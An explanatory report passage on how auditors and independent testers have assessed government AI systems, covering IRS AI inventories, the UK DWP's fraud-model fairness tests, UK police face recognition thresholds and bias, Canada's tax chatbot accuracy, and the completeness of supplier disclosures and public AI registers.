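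TIGTA had raised related problems in an earlier evaluation, *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024). It found that the IRS tracked its AI inconsistently, largely because federal guidance kept changing, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Reporting of AI Use Needs More Consistency, TIGTA Says* (2024). The IRS had 68 active or planned AI projects at the time. TIGTA's evaluation also reported that the agency has worked with AI-like technology since as early as 2008.

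GAO examined an IRS pilot programme that uses AI to select tax returns for audit. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the IRS had not finished documenting several elements of the models. GAO worried that the agency, which is losing staff, would lose knowledge of how the models worked and apply them inconsistently.

Another GAO report, also called *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and published in March, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS as of June 2025. The public inventory left out 65 of them because they were too sensitive or exempt as research. The agency had recently cut staff and had no plan to close the gaps in its AI skills. According to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*, the agency's research unit estimated its AI spending at over $28 million in fiscal year 2025, but this excluded maintenance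 and certain staff costs, which by themselves could add more than 30%.

TIGTA came closest to assessing accuracy in its review of the IRS's chatbots. In June 2026 it recommended that the IRS develop a way to measure the accuracy of its automated chat service for tax collection (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*). *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) adds that TIGTA considered the agency's data on chatbot performance unreliable. The IRS therefore could not tell how well its chatbots worked, and taxpayers still do not know how often they give wrong answers.

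### The UK benefits department's fairness tests

The clearest example of an external auditor commenting on a department's own tests comes from the UK. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the process, drawing on DWP's documents. The model scores each request, and DWP pauses payment on those above a threshold until a caseworker has reviewed the request. Caseworkers also receive a control group of requests. They make the final decision without seeing the scores or knowing which requests the model chose.

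#### Results that only the department had seen

DWP analysed the model's fairness in early 2024 but withheld the results, arguing that fraudsters could use them to learn how the model worked. That July, the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the NAO, reported in *Report on Accounts* (2024) that DWP saw no cause for concern in the results when considered alongside the safeguards for claimants.

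The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's view could still be right, because a statistically significant disparity may do little harm. But someone who read only the Comptroller's report would not have known about the disparities.

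In the same report, the Comptroller was much stricter about underpayments. DWP wanted one type excluded from the audit opinion on its accounts, and the Comptroller declined for lack of sufficient appropriate evidence. This was probably because the underpayments affected a formal audit opinion, while the fairness results were only part of the commentary. An auditor can mention a department's claim in commentary without giving any assurance about it, but few readers will notice the distinction.

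#### The published assessment

DWP published a new assessment in July 2025, and the NAO reviewed it that October. For each group of claimants, DWP compared how often the model marked requests as high risk with how often caseworkers then confirmed fraud in those requests. DWP wanted the two rates to be consistent.

In an invented example, the model flags 4% of requests from younger people and 4% from older people. Caseworkers confirm fraud in 30 of every 100 flagged requests from the younger group but only 15 of every 100 from the older group. The flag rates are equal, but 85 of every 100 flagged older people have done nothing wrong, compared with 70 of every 100 flagged younger people. Each wrongly flagged person has to find extra evidence before receiving the money.

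| What DWP measured | Result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals compared with confirmed fraud, by age and nationality | Disparities for claimants aged 45 and over and for non-UK nationals | Why they occur, and whether there are others for groups that DWP could not analyse |
| Delay to payments | A median of one day, compared with automatic approval | How long the slowest cases took |
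| Success in finding fraud risk | About three times that of a random control group | What share of flagged requests were legitimate |
| Savings from 2022-23 to 2024-25 | £4.4 million | The cost of building and running the model |

The NAO pointed out that DWP had analysed only age, one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects. DWP examines a characteristic only if it has data on at least 70% of the relevant people, to avoid biased results. It knew everyone's age because claimants must give their date of birth, but too few of the claimants the model flagged had answered its optional equality questionnaire. The threshold is a reasonable precaution, but it meant the new assessment could not show whether the earlier disparities by disability and marital status had gone away.

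The meaning of "three times more effective" also depends on how common fraud is. If caseworkers found fraud in 2% of the control group, they would find it in about 6% of flagged requests, and 94 of every 100 people flagged would be innocent. If they found it in 20% of the control group, about 40 of every 100 people flagged would be innocent. If DWP chooses the control group at random from all requests, it includes some that the model would have let through. DWP could then use the group to estimate how much fraud the model misses, but the NAO reports no such estimate.

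The savings are modest, averaging about £1.5 million a year. By comparison, DWP's published assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, puts the value of advances to new claimants in 2024-25 at £0.8 billion. DWP told the NAO that it could not separate the cost of the model from its other spending on data analysis, so nobody can say whether the model has saved more than it cost.

DWP concluded that it was still reasonable and proportionate to use the model, and promised further work on the disparities. The NAO made the evidence much easier to judge by setting out how DWP did the analysis, what it left out and who bears the burden of unnecessary checks. But the NAO's figures for savings, delays and effectiveness come from DWP. This reliance matters more as DWP adds models, and it had four others in development, including one to find undeclared earnings from self-employment.

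### Twelve audit offices on readiness for AI

The widest survey by auditors is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European organisation of national audit offices. Between May 2024 and December 2025, Israel's audit office coordinated the work with those of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. The offices voted on nine topics, including strategy, budgets, security, staff and government projects, and wrote more than 92 questions about them.

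The parallel audit measured how ready governments were for AI, not how any system behaved. Many questions had to be answered with a yes, a no or a number, because the 12 countries used different terms and counted different things. Some audit offices could not get an answer to every question. EUROSAI's totals are therefore partly based on what each government reported about itself.

All the governments reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published AI guidelines. Fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. Every country was short of AI experts and relied on outside suppliers for its computing infrastructure. Many reported productivity gains, but they did not monitor their projects consistently, and their indicators tended to measure efficiency more than service quality, model performance or risk. EUROSAI concluded that governments were introducing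 AI faster than they could prove its effects. It also found that they often lacked consistent, testable assurance that their ethical principles were being followed.

These results make the findings in the Netherlands and at the IRS look less like local failures. If a government does not track how its models perform, auditors will have few performance figures to check. But the parallel audit cannot show that a better-prepared government has more accurate systems. A government with a strategy, a budget and an oversight body could still run a chatbot that misstates the rules on housing benefit.

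### Why auditors find missing records more easily than wrong answers

Auditors who work from records are good at finding what is missing. If the rules require an impact assessment and the agency cannot produce one, the auditors can report and defend that finding without access to the model or help from a data scientist. They can do the same when nobody owns or monitors a system. Such audits can also cover dozens of systems with the resources needed to test a few in depth.

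An existing assessment shows only that somebody filled in a form, and perhaps that they thought carefully about it. To check whether its error rate is right, the auditors would have to examine individual cases, and most of these audits had a different purpose. GAO was answering the Senate's question about guidance and oversight, TIGTA was applying federal rules that call for documents, and EUROSAI's members wanted to compare countries. The Dutch auditors did set out to judge individual algorithms, but they relied on evidence from the audited bodies, and bodies that had not monitored a model's performance often had no evidence about the model.

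Staffing also limits what auditors can attempt. Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*, argue that audit offices will have to adapt their staff and technology to AI. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of graduates specialising in AI in the United States chose a government job over academia or the private sector.

Officials told the NAO that it was sometimes hard to be transparent about fraud controls without helping fraudsters. This is a weaker reason for withholding files from auditors, who can read them in confidence.

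It is reasonable for auditors to start with records. If an agency cannot say which version of a model it uses, auditors would have to reconstruct such basic facts before they could interpret an accuracy test. But an audit of records does not test whether the system works, so a minister should not present a clean one as evidence that it does.

Audit offices can use error rates in their work when somebody measures them regularly. DWP publishes yearly estimates of how much benefit it pays wrongly, and the NAO reports that the overpayment rate for Universal Credit was 9.7% in 2024-25. The Comptroller uses such estimates to decide whether to qualify the audit opinion on DWP's benefit spending. DWP has no obligation to publish similar estimates for its fraud model. An annual estimate of how many legitimate requests the model flags and how much fraud it misses would give the NAO comparable figures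 to audit. In a few countries, auditors have instead tested live systems themselves.

### Whether the findings led to change

The best evidence of change concerns documentation and disclosure. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen write that Dutch organisations gave privacy a higher priority after the audits and made "significant leaps" in documenting how they process data. Other bodies have based guidelines for the public and private sectors on the audit framework. This is the audit office's own account of its influence, and it does not show whether any algorithm now makes fewer mistakes.

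The Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using one of its algorithms, which assessed applications for personal budgets. The Netherlands Court of Audit warned that this also carried risks, since civil servants would have to do more by hand and would receive fewer warnings of possible misuse.

In the UK, auditors and Parliament together put pressure on DWP. In December 2023 the Committee of Public Accounts, the MPs who examine government spending with the NAO's help, recommended that DWP consider how machine learning affected legitimate claims. In January 2025 the committee was still concerned and asked DWP to share its results. DWP briefed the committee in private that June and published the new assessment in July, 19 months after the first recommendation. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* partly credits the charity's own evidence, which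 the committee had cited. The charity welcomed DWP's promise to publish but wanted more done about fairness and transparency.

The IRS usually accepts its auditors' recommendations, and FedScoop reports that it took steps to improve the documentation of its models for selecting tax audits. Yet in September 2026 TIGTA found similar documentation gaps in other AI projects. An agency can fix the files an auditor has read without changing how it keeps records. Auditors therefore learn more by returning to request a new project's records than by counting accepted recommendations.

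DWP has published one assessment, but its figures are still not routinely available. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those DWP had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the minister's reply that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That reply could be true even if DWP uses a model that sends requests for advances to a caseworker for review. The minister gave no referral or outcome rates for any model.

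## Independent re-tests of systems in use

In a few cases, outsiders have measured for themselves how often a government system makes mistakes. The most thorough tests were of face recognition used by British police, and one of the smallest was of a Canadian tax chatbot.

Outsiders can also change what official testers look for. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST tested face recognition products for years without comparing demographic groups. It started only after Gender Shades, an audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group. NIST then found that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

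| System | Tester and access | Sample | Evidence the public body already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK national police face search | Government laboratory, running the software on police custody photographs | 401 volunteers, about 180,000 photographs | Its own 2022 tests, which showed differences by sex and race |
| Live cameras in Essex | University team in the street, then the same laboratory with recorded footage | 188 actors in the street test | US test results from 2022, passed on by the supplier |
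| Canada Revenue Agency chatbot | National audit office, putting questions to the public service | Six questions | Internal tests that met a 70% accuracy threshold |

### The national police face search

UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. Software scores how similar each pair of faces is and lists the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator looks through the list, and an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms. Police run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test it commissioned.

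*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, describes that test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It built a database of custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose own photograph was in the database, and 3,914 searches with the volunteer's photograph removed, where any match would be wrong.

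With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. That is an excellent result, but it says nothing about searches for people who are not in the database. For those, the threshold makes an enormous difference:

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, all volunteers | Wrong match, White women | Wrong match, Black women | Wrong match, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
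| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

The strict setting of 0.90 removed the disparity in wrong matches between groups, because the software made none. But at that setting it found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

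Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that wrong matches were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for White women at certain settings. That figure comes from the 0.80 setting, where the rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. The ratio is a poor guide to how serious the problem is. The 0.1% probably represents a single wrong match, so one more would have halved the ratio. At 0.70, the ratio is below five, but the gap between the two rates is 57 percentage points, up from about 10 at 0.80.

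The difference between ethnic groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 tests. The overall difference between women and men is less certain, because its p-value was 0.025 and the laboratory made about a dozen comparisons without correcting for their number.

#### Which threshold the police use

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but the Home Office says that at the police's operational setting the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where wrong matches and group differences appear. The Home Office also says the software favours some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances". This seems to understate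 the problem, since the affected groups include women, Black and Asian people and anyone under 42.

The NPCC learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered forces to raise the threshold. Under this stricter setting, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed its decision the following month.

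The laboratory's results would not have predicted such a steep fall, from 56% to 14%, since even at 0.90 the software found 92% of the volunteers who were in the database. However, the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and stills from security cameras may not be. The forces could well have lost real leads, but the fall counts every match, right or wrong, so it doesn't measure how many useful ones they lost. The police could have measured this by rerunning searches from closed cases in which they knew the culprit, using both thresholds.

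#### Whose faces are in the test

The mix of people in a test can matter as much as the threshold. With equal weight on each group, 34% of searches for people who were not in the database returned a wrong match at a threshold of 0.70. When the laboratory kept the same software and threshold but reweighted the searches to match police arrests, most of which are of White men, the figure fell to 13%.

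The reweighting also reduced Black women's share of the top-ranked wrong matches from 37% to 9%. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of people the police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. That is true of each group's share of wrong matches, but Black women made up only about 1% of the arrests, so their 9% share of wrong matches was still about nine times their share of the searches.

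If the software wrongly matches a picture of a suspect, the person at risk is the stranger whose custody photograph comes up, not the suspect. The laboratory sorted its error rates by the group of the person searched for. Those rates are only an approximate guide to who gets wrongly listed, although most wrong matches were to people in the same group as the person searched for.

The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test. Even if only 1% of its photographs are of Black women, that would be about 190,000, compared with 30,000 in the laboratory. Each search for a Black woman would then have more chances to find a lookalike, so at any given threshold these searches may return lookalikes more often than the laboratory's rates suggest.

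#### What the Home Office already knew

The Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more wrong matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The laboratory's test confirmed the problem and also measured these differences at each threshold.

The software was also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the supplier released that version in 2020 and had updated the software several times since.

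The results were slow to reach ministers, the regulator and the public. According to a Home Office minister's written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026), the National Physical Laboratory shared initial findings in March 2024, and ministers first heard of the bias that October. The results were published in December 2025, 21 months after the initial findings were shared. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

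In response to the findings, the Home Office bought a new algorithm, which the laboratory has also tested, and the police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

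### Live cameras in Essex

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. Essex Police began regular use in August 2024 with software from the company Corsight. The force's equality assessment (Essex Police, 2026) lists the evidence it held, including July 2022 test results from two US government bodies, which the supplier had provided during procurement. Government testers had examined the supplier's software, but not with Essex's cameras or watchlists, or on its streets. The campaign group Big Brother Watch was therefore only partly fair in accusing the force of taking the company's claims at face value and deploying an untested system.

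Ordinary deployments could not fill this gap, because when a wanted person walks past and the system does not react, nobody knows that it has missed someone. Operational trials of this kind were common in earlier years. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* describes ten that London's Metropolitan Police ran between 2016 and 2019, which looked for real suspects instead of volunteers.

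University of Cambridge researchers tested Essex Police's live facial recognition system by having 188 actors walk past working cameras in Chelmsford, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The researchers knew who was on the watchlist, so they could count how many of those people the system missed. At the force's threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people it should have, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

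The National Physical Laboratory tested the same product on footage it had already used to test two other forces' systems. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports an identification rate of 89% and a false alert rate of 0.017%, with 18,000 people on the watchlist. Some of the gap between 51% and 89% may come from different settings. But both studies found that conditions such as the surroundings affected performance, so a force should not expect its own van on a busy street to match laboratory results.

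#### One system, two verdicts

Both studies found that the software was better at correctly identifying Black men than any other group. Cambridge considered the difference statistically significant, but the laboratory did not. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports both results and the force's interpretation of them.

The verdicts may be less contradictory than they look. When a system identifies nearly everyone, there is little room for identification rates to differ between groups, but there is much more when it identifies only half. The verdicts can also depend on the size of the test. In its work on the police database, the laboratory counted a system as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant, which is easier to achieve in a smaller test.

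Accounts of false alerts also differ. Essex Police says neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. But Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the Cambridge researchers as finding six false identifications, four of which involved Black people. Black people accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, or 23.8%. If the errors were independent and unrelated to race, four or more of the six would involve Black people about 3% of the time.

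The researchers called this "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right because the actors evidently walked past many times, and one man who happened to resemble someone on the watchlist could have caused several of the errors. Nobody has proved a disparity in false alerts, but Essex Police overstates the case by saying that there was no evidence of one.

#### Whether a correct match can be unfair

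Essex Police considers false alerts the "central national concern" and finds the studies reassuring because they were rare. Wilding and Booth instead emphasised that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people. The force objects to that word because the software only looks for people officers have already put on the watchlist.

The two sides are arguing about the same measurement. A higher chance of identification benefits a missing child on the watchlist. But if two men are wanted for the same offence and the cameras are more likely to identify the Black man, he is more likely to be arrested than the White man. A test that counts only false alerts would not measure this difference.

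The force also checked its earlier deployments and found no disparity after an alert, a police intervention or an arrest. Those records begin with the alert, so they exclude everyone the cameras failed to recognise. The force does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, which it would need to see whether some groups trigger more alerts than their numbers on the list would suggest.

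#### How the threshold changes the answer

*Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, Science & Technology in Policing's official summary of the laboratory's test, reports that the testers assessed fairness at thresholds of 63, 55 and 50 and found no significant differences at 63 or 55. The summary includes no such assurance for 50. Essex Police lists the thresholds that passed as 55, 60 and 65, and an assessor would want to know why the two accounts differ.

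The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, recommended staying at 50 or above unless there was an exceptional need to find more people. He also saw no support for going above 55, because the system would miss more dangerous offenders. The force chose 55, the lowest setting that both accounts describe as fair.

A very small change in the match threshold can change whether a test finds a significant difference between groups. In an earlier test, the National Physical Laboratory (2023) examined NEC software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Computer Weekly reports that the laboratory found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.60. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports a significant imbalance in false matches affecting Black people at 0.58 and 0.56. Each supplier has its own scoring scale, so these thresholds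 cannot be compared with Essex's 55 or with those for the police database.

The size of the watchlist also affects the false match rate. At a threshold of 0.60, the laboratory expected one false match for every 6,000 faces with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and one for every 60,000 with a smaller list. A police force that tests with a short list and later adds thousands of names can no longer rely on its old result.

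Critics and police have also quoted error rates with different denominators. Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* covers a 2019 study in which Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex examined the Metropolitan Police's trials and looked at the share of matches that were wrong. A rate of one false match per 6,000 faces can describe the same system. If 60,000 people walk past, that rate produces ten false matches, and if the cameras also correctly identify two or three wanted people, about four in five matches are wrong. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the rate per match, while the rate per face measures a passer-by's risk of being wrongly matched.

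#### What Essex did next

The force stopped using the cameras after it received the Cambridge results. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that it stopped because of possible accuracy and bias risks. The force consulted a local data ethics committee, which advised it not to favour either study, and revised its procedures. It started using the cameras again in April 2026.

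In an announcement, the company claims 57 arrests and no false matches since then, among 353,000 scanned faces. At the laboratory's rate of 0.017%, there would have been about 60 false matches. A shorter watchlist could explain much of the difference, and so could better software, since the supplier says it has reduced the disparity between groups. But if Essex now uses an updated version, both studies apply to the old one, and the evidence that the new one is fair comes largely from the supplier's statements and the force's own monitoring.

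### Six questions for a tax chatbot

The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, used rules that people had written to answer questions from the public. Canada's Auditor General tested it in 2025 as part of an audit of the agency's contact centres. The test required very little access, because anyone could type a question into Charlie.

The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered two of six tax questions correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six, according to Particle's *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reports that Charlie gave correct information "about one-third of time", a fraction that doesn't show how few questions were asked.

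Two correct answers out of six is compatible with a true accuracy of about 10% to 70%. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that the agency's internal testing had at one point shown Charlie meeting a 70% threshold. A chatbot with 70% accuracy would have about a 7% chance of getting two or fewer out of six right. The Auditor General's result therefore casts doubt on the agency's figure without disproving it. The six questions also do not prove that the other tools were better, because Charlie trailed by only three answers.

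The agency's own threshold is arguably the more worrying number. A service that just met it would answer three in ten questions wrongly, and Charlie had received over 18 million questions. Anyone could have seen this possible problem without an outside test.

The auditors tested human staff much more thoroughly. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2025) placed 167 calls to the agency's contact centres between February and May 2025. Agents accurately answered just over 54% of the questions about business tax or benefits, but only 17% of those about individual tax. The agency paid little attention to accuracy, which made up less than 9% of an agent's performance score.

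These calls provide a baseline that tests of government AI often lack. A chatbot that is right a third of the time is a poor service, but it might be no worse than the telephone line. The auditors' figures are not enough to tell, because six answers are too few and the callers may have asked harder questions.

The Canada Revenue Agency replaced Charlie within weeks of the audit. In its briefing for MPs, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency accepted the findings but asked them to consider some "nuances". It promised a generative version that would draw on over 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000, and reported that this version was about 90% accurate in tests before release. The Auditor General's result applies only to the old version, so the 90% figure has not been independently checked.

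### Which objections to outside tests hold

The Canadian agency could estimate the new chatbot's accuracy in real use by checking a random sample of answers, although it said that it could not confirm accuracy without reviewing every interaction. If staff checked 400 randomly chosen answers and found 90% of them correct, the agency would know the true rate to within about three percentage points.

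Operators have a stronger case when they object that a test was too small or covered an old version. Charlie's six questions and Cambridge's six false identifications are both weak evidence. The size objection has little force against the police database test, which found differences between ethnic groups far too large to be due to chance. An operator who rejects a result because the software has since changed also cannot rely on any favourable test of the earlier version.

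The Home Office's main defence is that people check every match before police act on it. The laboratory tested only the software, so its error rates don't measure how often police wrongly suspected someone. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database by November 2025, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a wrong match.

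This defence depends on how well officers reject wrong matches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face recognition, summarises the inspectorate's findings from November 2026. Police had made 291,341 searches in the year to March, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Some officers had relied too heavily on matches without enough other checks, and forces did not always record their searches. Human review may still catch most errors, but the Home Office cannot show this without records of what officers did with the matches. It could test officers directly by mixing known wrong matches into the lists they review.

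Whoever commissions a test can also influence when others learn the result. By Raji and colleagues' definitions, the laboratory's work for the Home Office was closer to a second-party audit, which a customer commissions to check a supplier, than to a third-party audit. The laboratory was independent of the software company, but the Home Office was the customer and published the report itself. The government now plans to set up an independent body to monitor how police use face recognition and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). It could require forces to disclose their thresholds and publish test results by a fixed date.

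## Studies of supplier disclosures and public AI registers

An outsider who cannot test a system has to start with what its supplier and the deploying body have written down. Three studies published in 2026 examined how much those documents contain: fact sheets that suppliers completed for US local governments, the US federal inventory of AI uses, and Canada's federal AI register. In each case, a reader could learn a system's purpose much more easily than how well it worked.

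### What suppliers tell public buyers

The GovAI Coalition, which began as a group of US state and local governments, has a standard FactSheet with 23 open questions for AI suppliers, on topics including training data, performance and independent evaluations. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive). They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, and settled disagreements by discussion.

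Suppliers did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Another ten FactSheets named the kind of data, such as old project files from municipal permit offices, but rarely identified the municipalities.

Of the 39, 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a figure without describing the test, for example "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No supplier reported a test on a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat a test or compare two products on the same questions. One supplier answered the performance question by reporting that its tool cut the time needed to write a report by 70 to 90 percent. That figure is useful, but it does not measure the accuracy of the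 reports.

Many suppliers treated the FactSheet as advertising, which is understandable because the coalition publishes completed ones in a searchable list of products. Some buyers had little interest in technical detail. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that the answers are complete, so they may not challenge a vague claim of "high accuracy".

The FactSheets worked better for starting a conversation with suppliers. One supplier wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", which at least gives a buyer an obvious next question. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone. They volunteered with the coalition during the study, which gave them good access but also some stake in the FactSheet's success. Their sample is small, and suppliers who want business from coalition members may disclose more than others do.

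### Why suppliers hold back

The suppliers' main worry was that anything they gave a public body could become public. "Everything's FOIAed," one said, referring to freedom of information law, and the answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without legal staff worried most.

This explains missing details about prompts and fine-tuning better than it explains missing test results. A competitor learns little from an error rate on 500 cases, but a supplier with a poor error rate has an obvious reason to withhold it. If fear of publicity is the main cause, suppliers should disclose more on FactSheets that the public cannot see. Some of the 39 FactSheets were of this kind, so researchers could check whether they disclose more.

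Other suppliers did not have the information. Those that had built their product on a model such as GPT-4 could not see its training data. Several people suggested changing the form, for instance by adding standard answers for the most common models.

### Three years of US federal inventories

The US inventory is much larger. Each entry consists of an agency's answers to a questionnaire from OMB about one use of AI, and the total grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the three releases. (A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped clean and written over.)

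Entries do not keep the same identifier from year to year, so the researchers matched them by title, description and agency unit, and reviewed doubtful pairs by hand. They found 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. OMB cut the file from 62 fields to 36 between those releases, so the researchers compared responses only where the rules required an answer in both years.

Agencies had classified 272 of the matched uses as affecting rights or safety in 2024. A year later they placed 228 of these in the new high-impact category. They no longer had to complete entries on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for the other 44. Agencies moved 28 of those 44 directly to the ordinary category. The rules did not require them to explain that move, and they gave no explanation for 18 of the 28.

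The other 16 went into an intermediate category that did require a written justification. The Department of Justice used the same sentence to justify all 32 of its entries in that category. One of the department's offices also classified PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, as high-impact, while another did not.

In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the model's features. In 2025 it left the questions about data and demographic features blank, although nothing indicates that the system had changed.

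Such gaps are better evidence of how an agency fills in forms than of what its AI is like. The Department of Justice accounted for 105 of the 140 data descriptions that were new in 2025, and Veterans Affairs for 34 of the 46 that disappeared. A field may also be blank because the agency is late in completing it. After a deadline in April 2026, Veterans Affairs completed its risk-management answers for most of its AI uses and moved the rest to categories that did not require those answers.

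OMB also dropped its 2024 question about whether documents such as performance metrics were available for review, which was probably the most useful question for an assessor. Agencies had reported complete documentation for 17.2% of entries, limited documentation for 31.9% and none for 16.3%. In 2025, OMB moved common commercial tools to a separate file. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, but they did not have to describe the data or human oversight involved in any particular use.

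An assessor can still use the inventory to choose which systems to examine, but should also read older releases, because an old entry may describe a system more fully than the current one. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a change log and a stated reason for every reclassification.

### The Canadian and UK registers

Das also led a study of all 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025 (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026, *Bureaucratic Silences*). The team counted the answers in fixed fields and coded the descriptions for information about the algorithm, the organisation around it and the judgement of its staff.

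The register did not specify data practices for 24.4% of the systems. Many entries listed smaller backlogs or faster work as expected benefits, but they rarely explained how staff learn to interpret the outputs or notice failures. Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, uses 28 banks of personal data. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags.

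Chinook, software that immigration staff use to process visa applications, does not appear by name. The researchers could not tell whether the department had left it out or listed it under another name. They also cite an outside count of 303 automated tools, only 4% of which had a publicly available government assessment.

UK departments publish their records using a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125 published records and reports that the government met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover the departments' associated public bodies, tools introduced later or tools that nobody had identified.

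*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), a comparison of China and the UK, describes the UK records as self-declared and not reviewed or verified. A senior official in each public body is responsible for the accuracy of its records. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, a body can withhold details that would harm law enforcement, help people game a process or damage someone's commercial interests.

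Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* mentions a March 2026 evaluation of how far the records increase public understanding and trust, which is a separate question from whether they are complete. The totals for the three countries do not show completeness either, because each government has its own rules about what to list.

### Who holds the evidence for a bought-in system

Canadian departments built 43.3% of the systems in their register and got 38.1% from outside suppliers. Microsoft alone accounted for 46 systems. When a department buys a system, several organisations may each hold part of the evidence.

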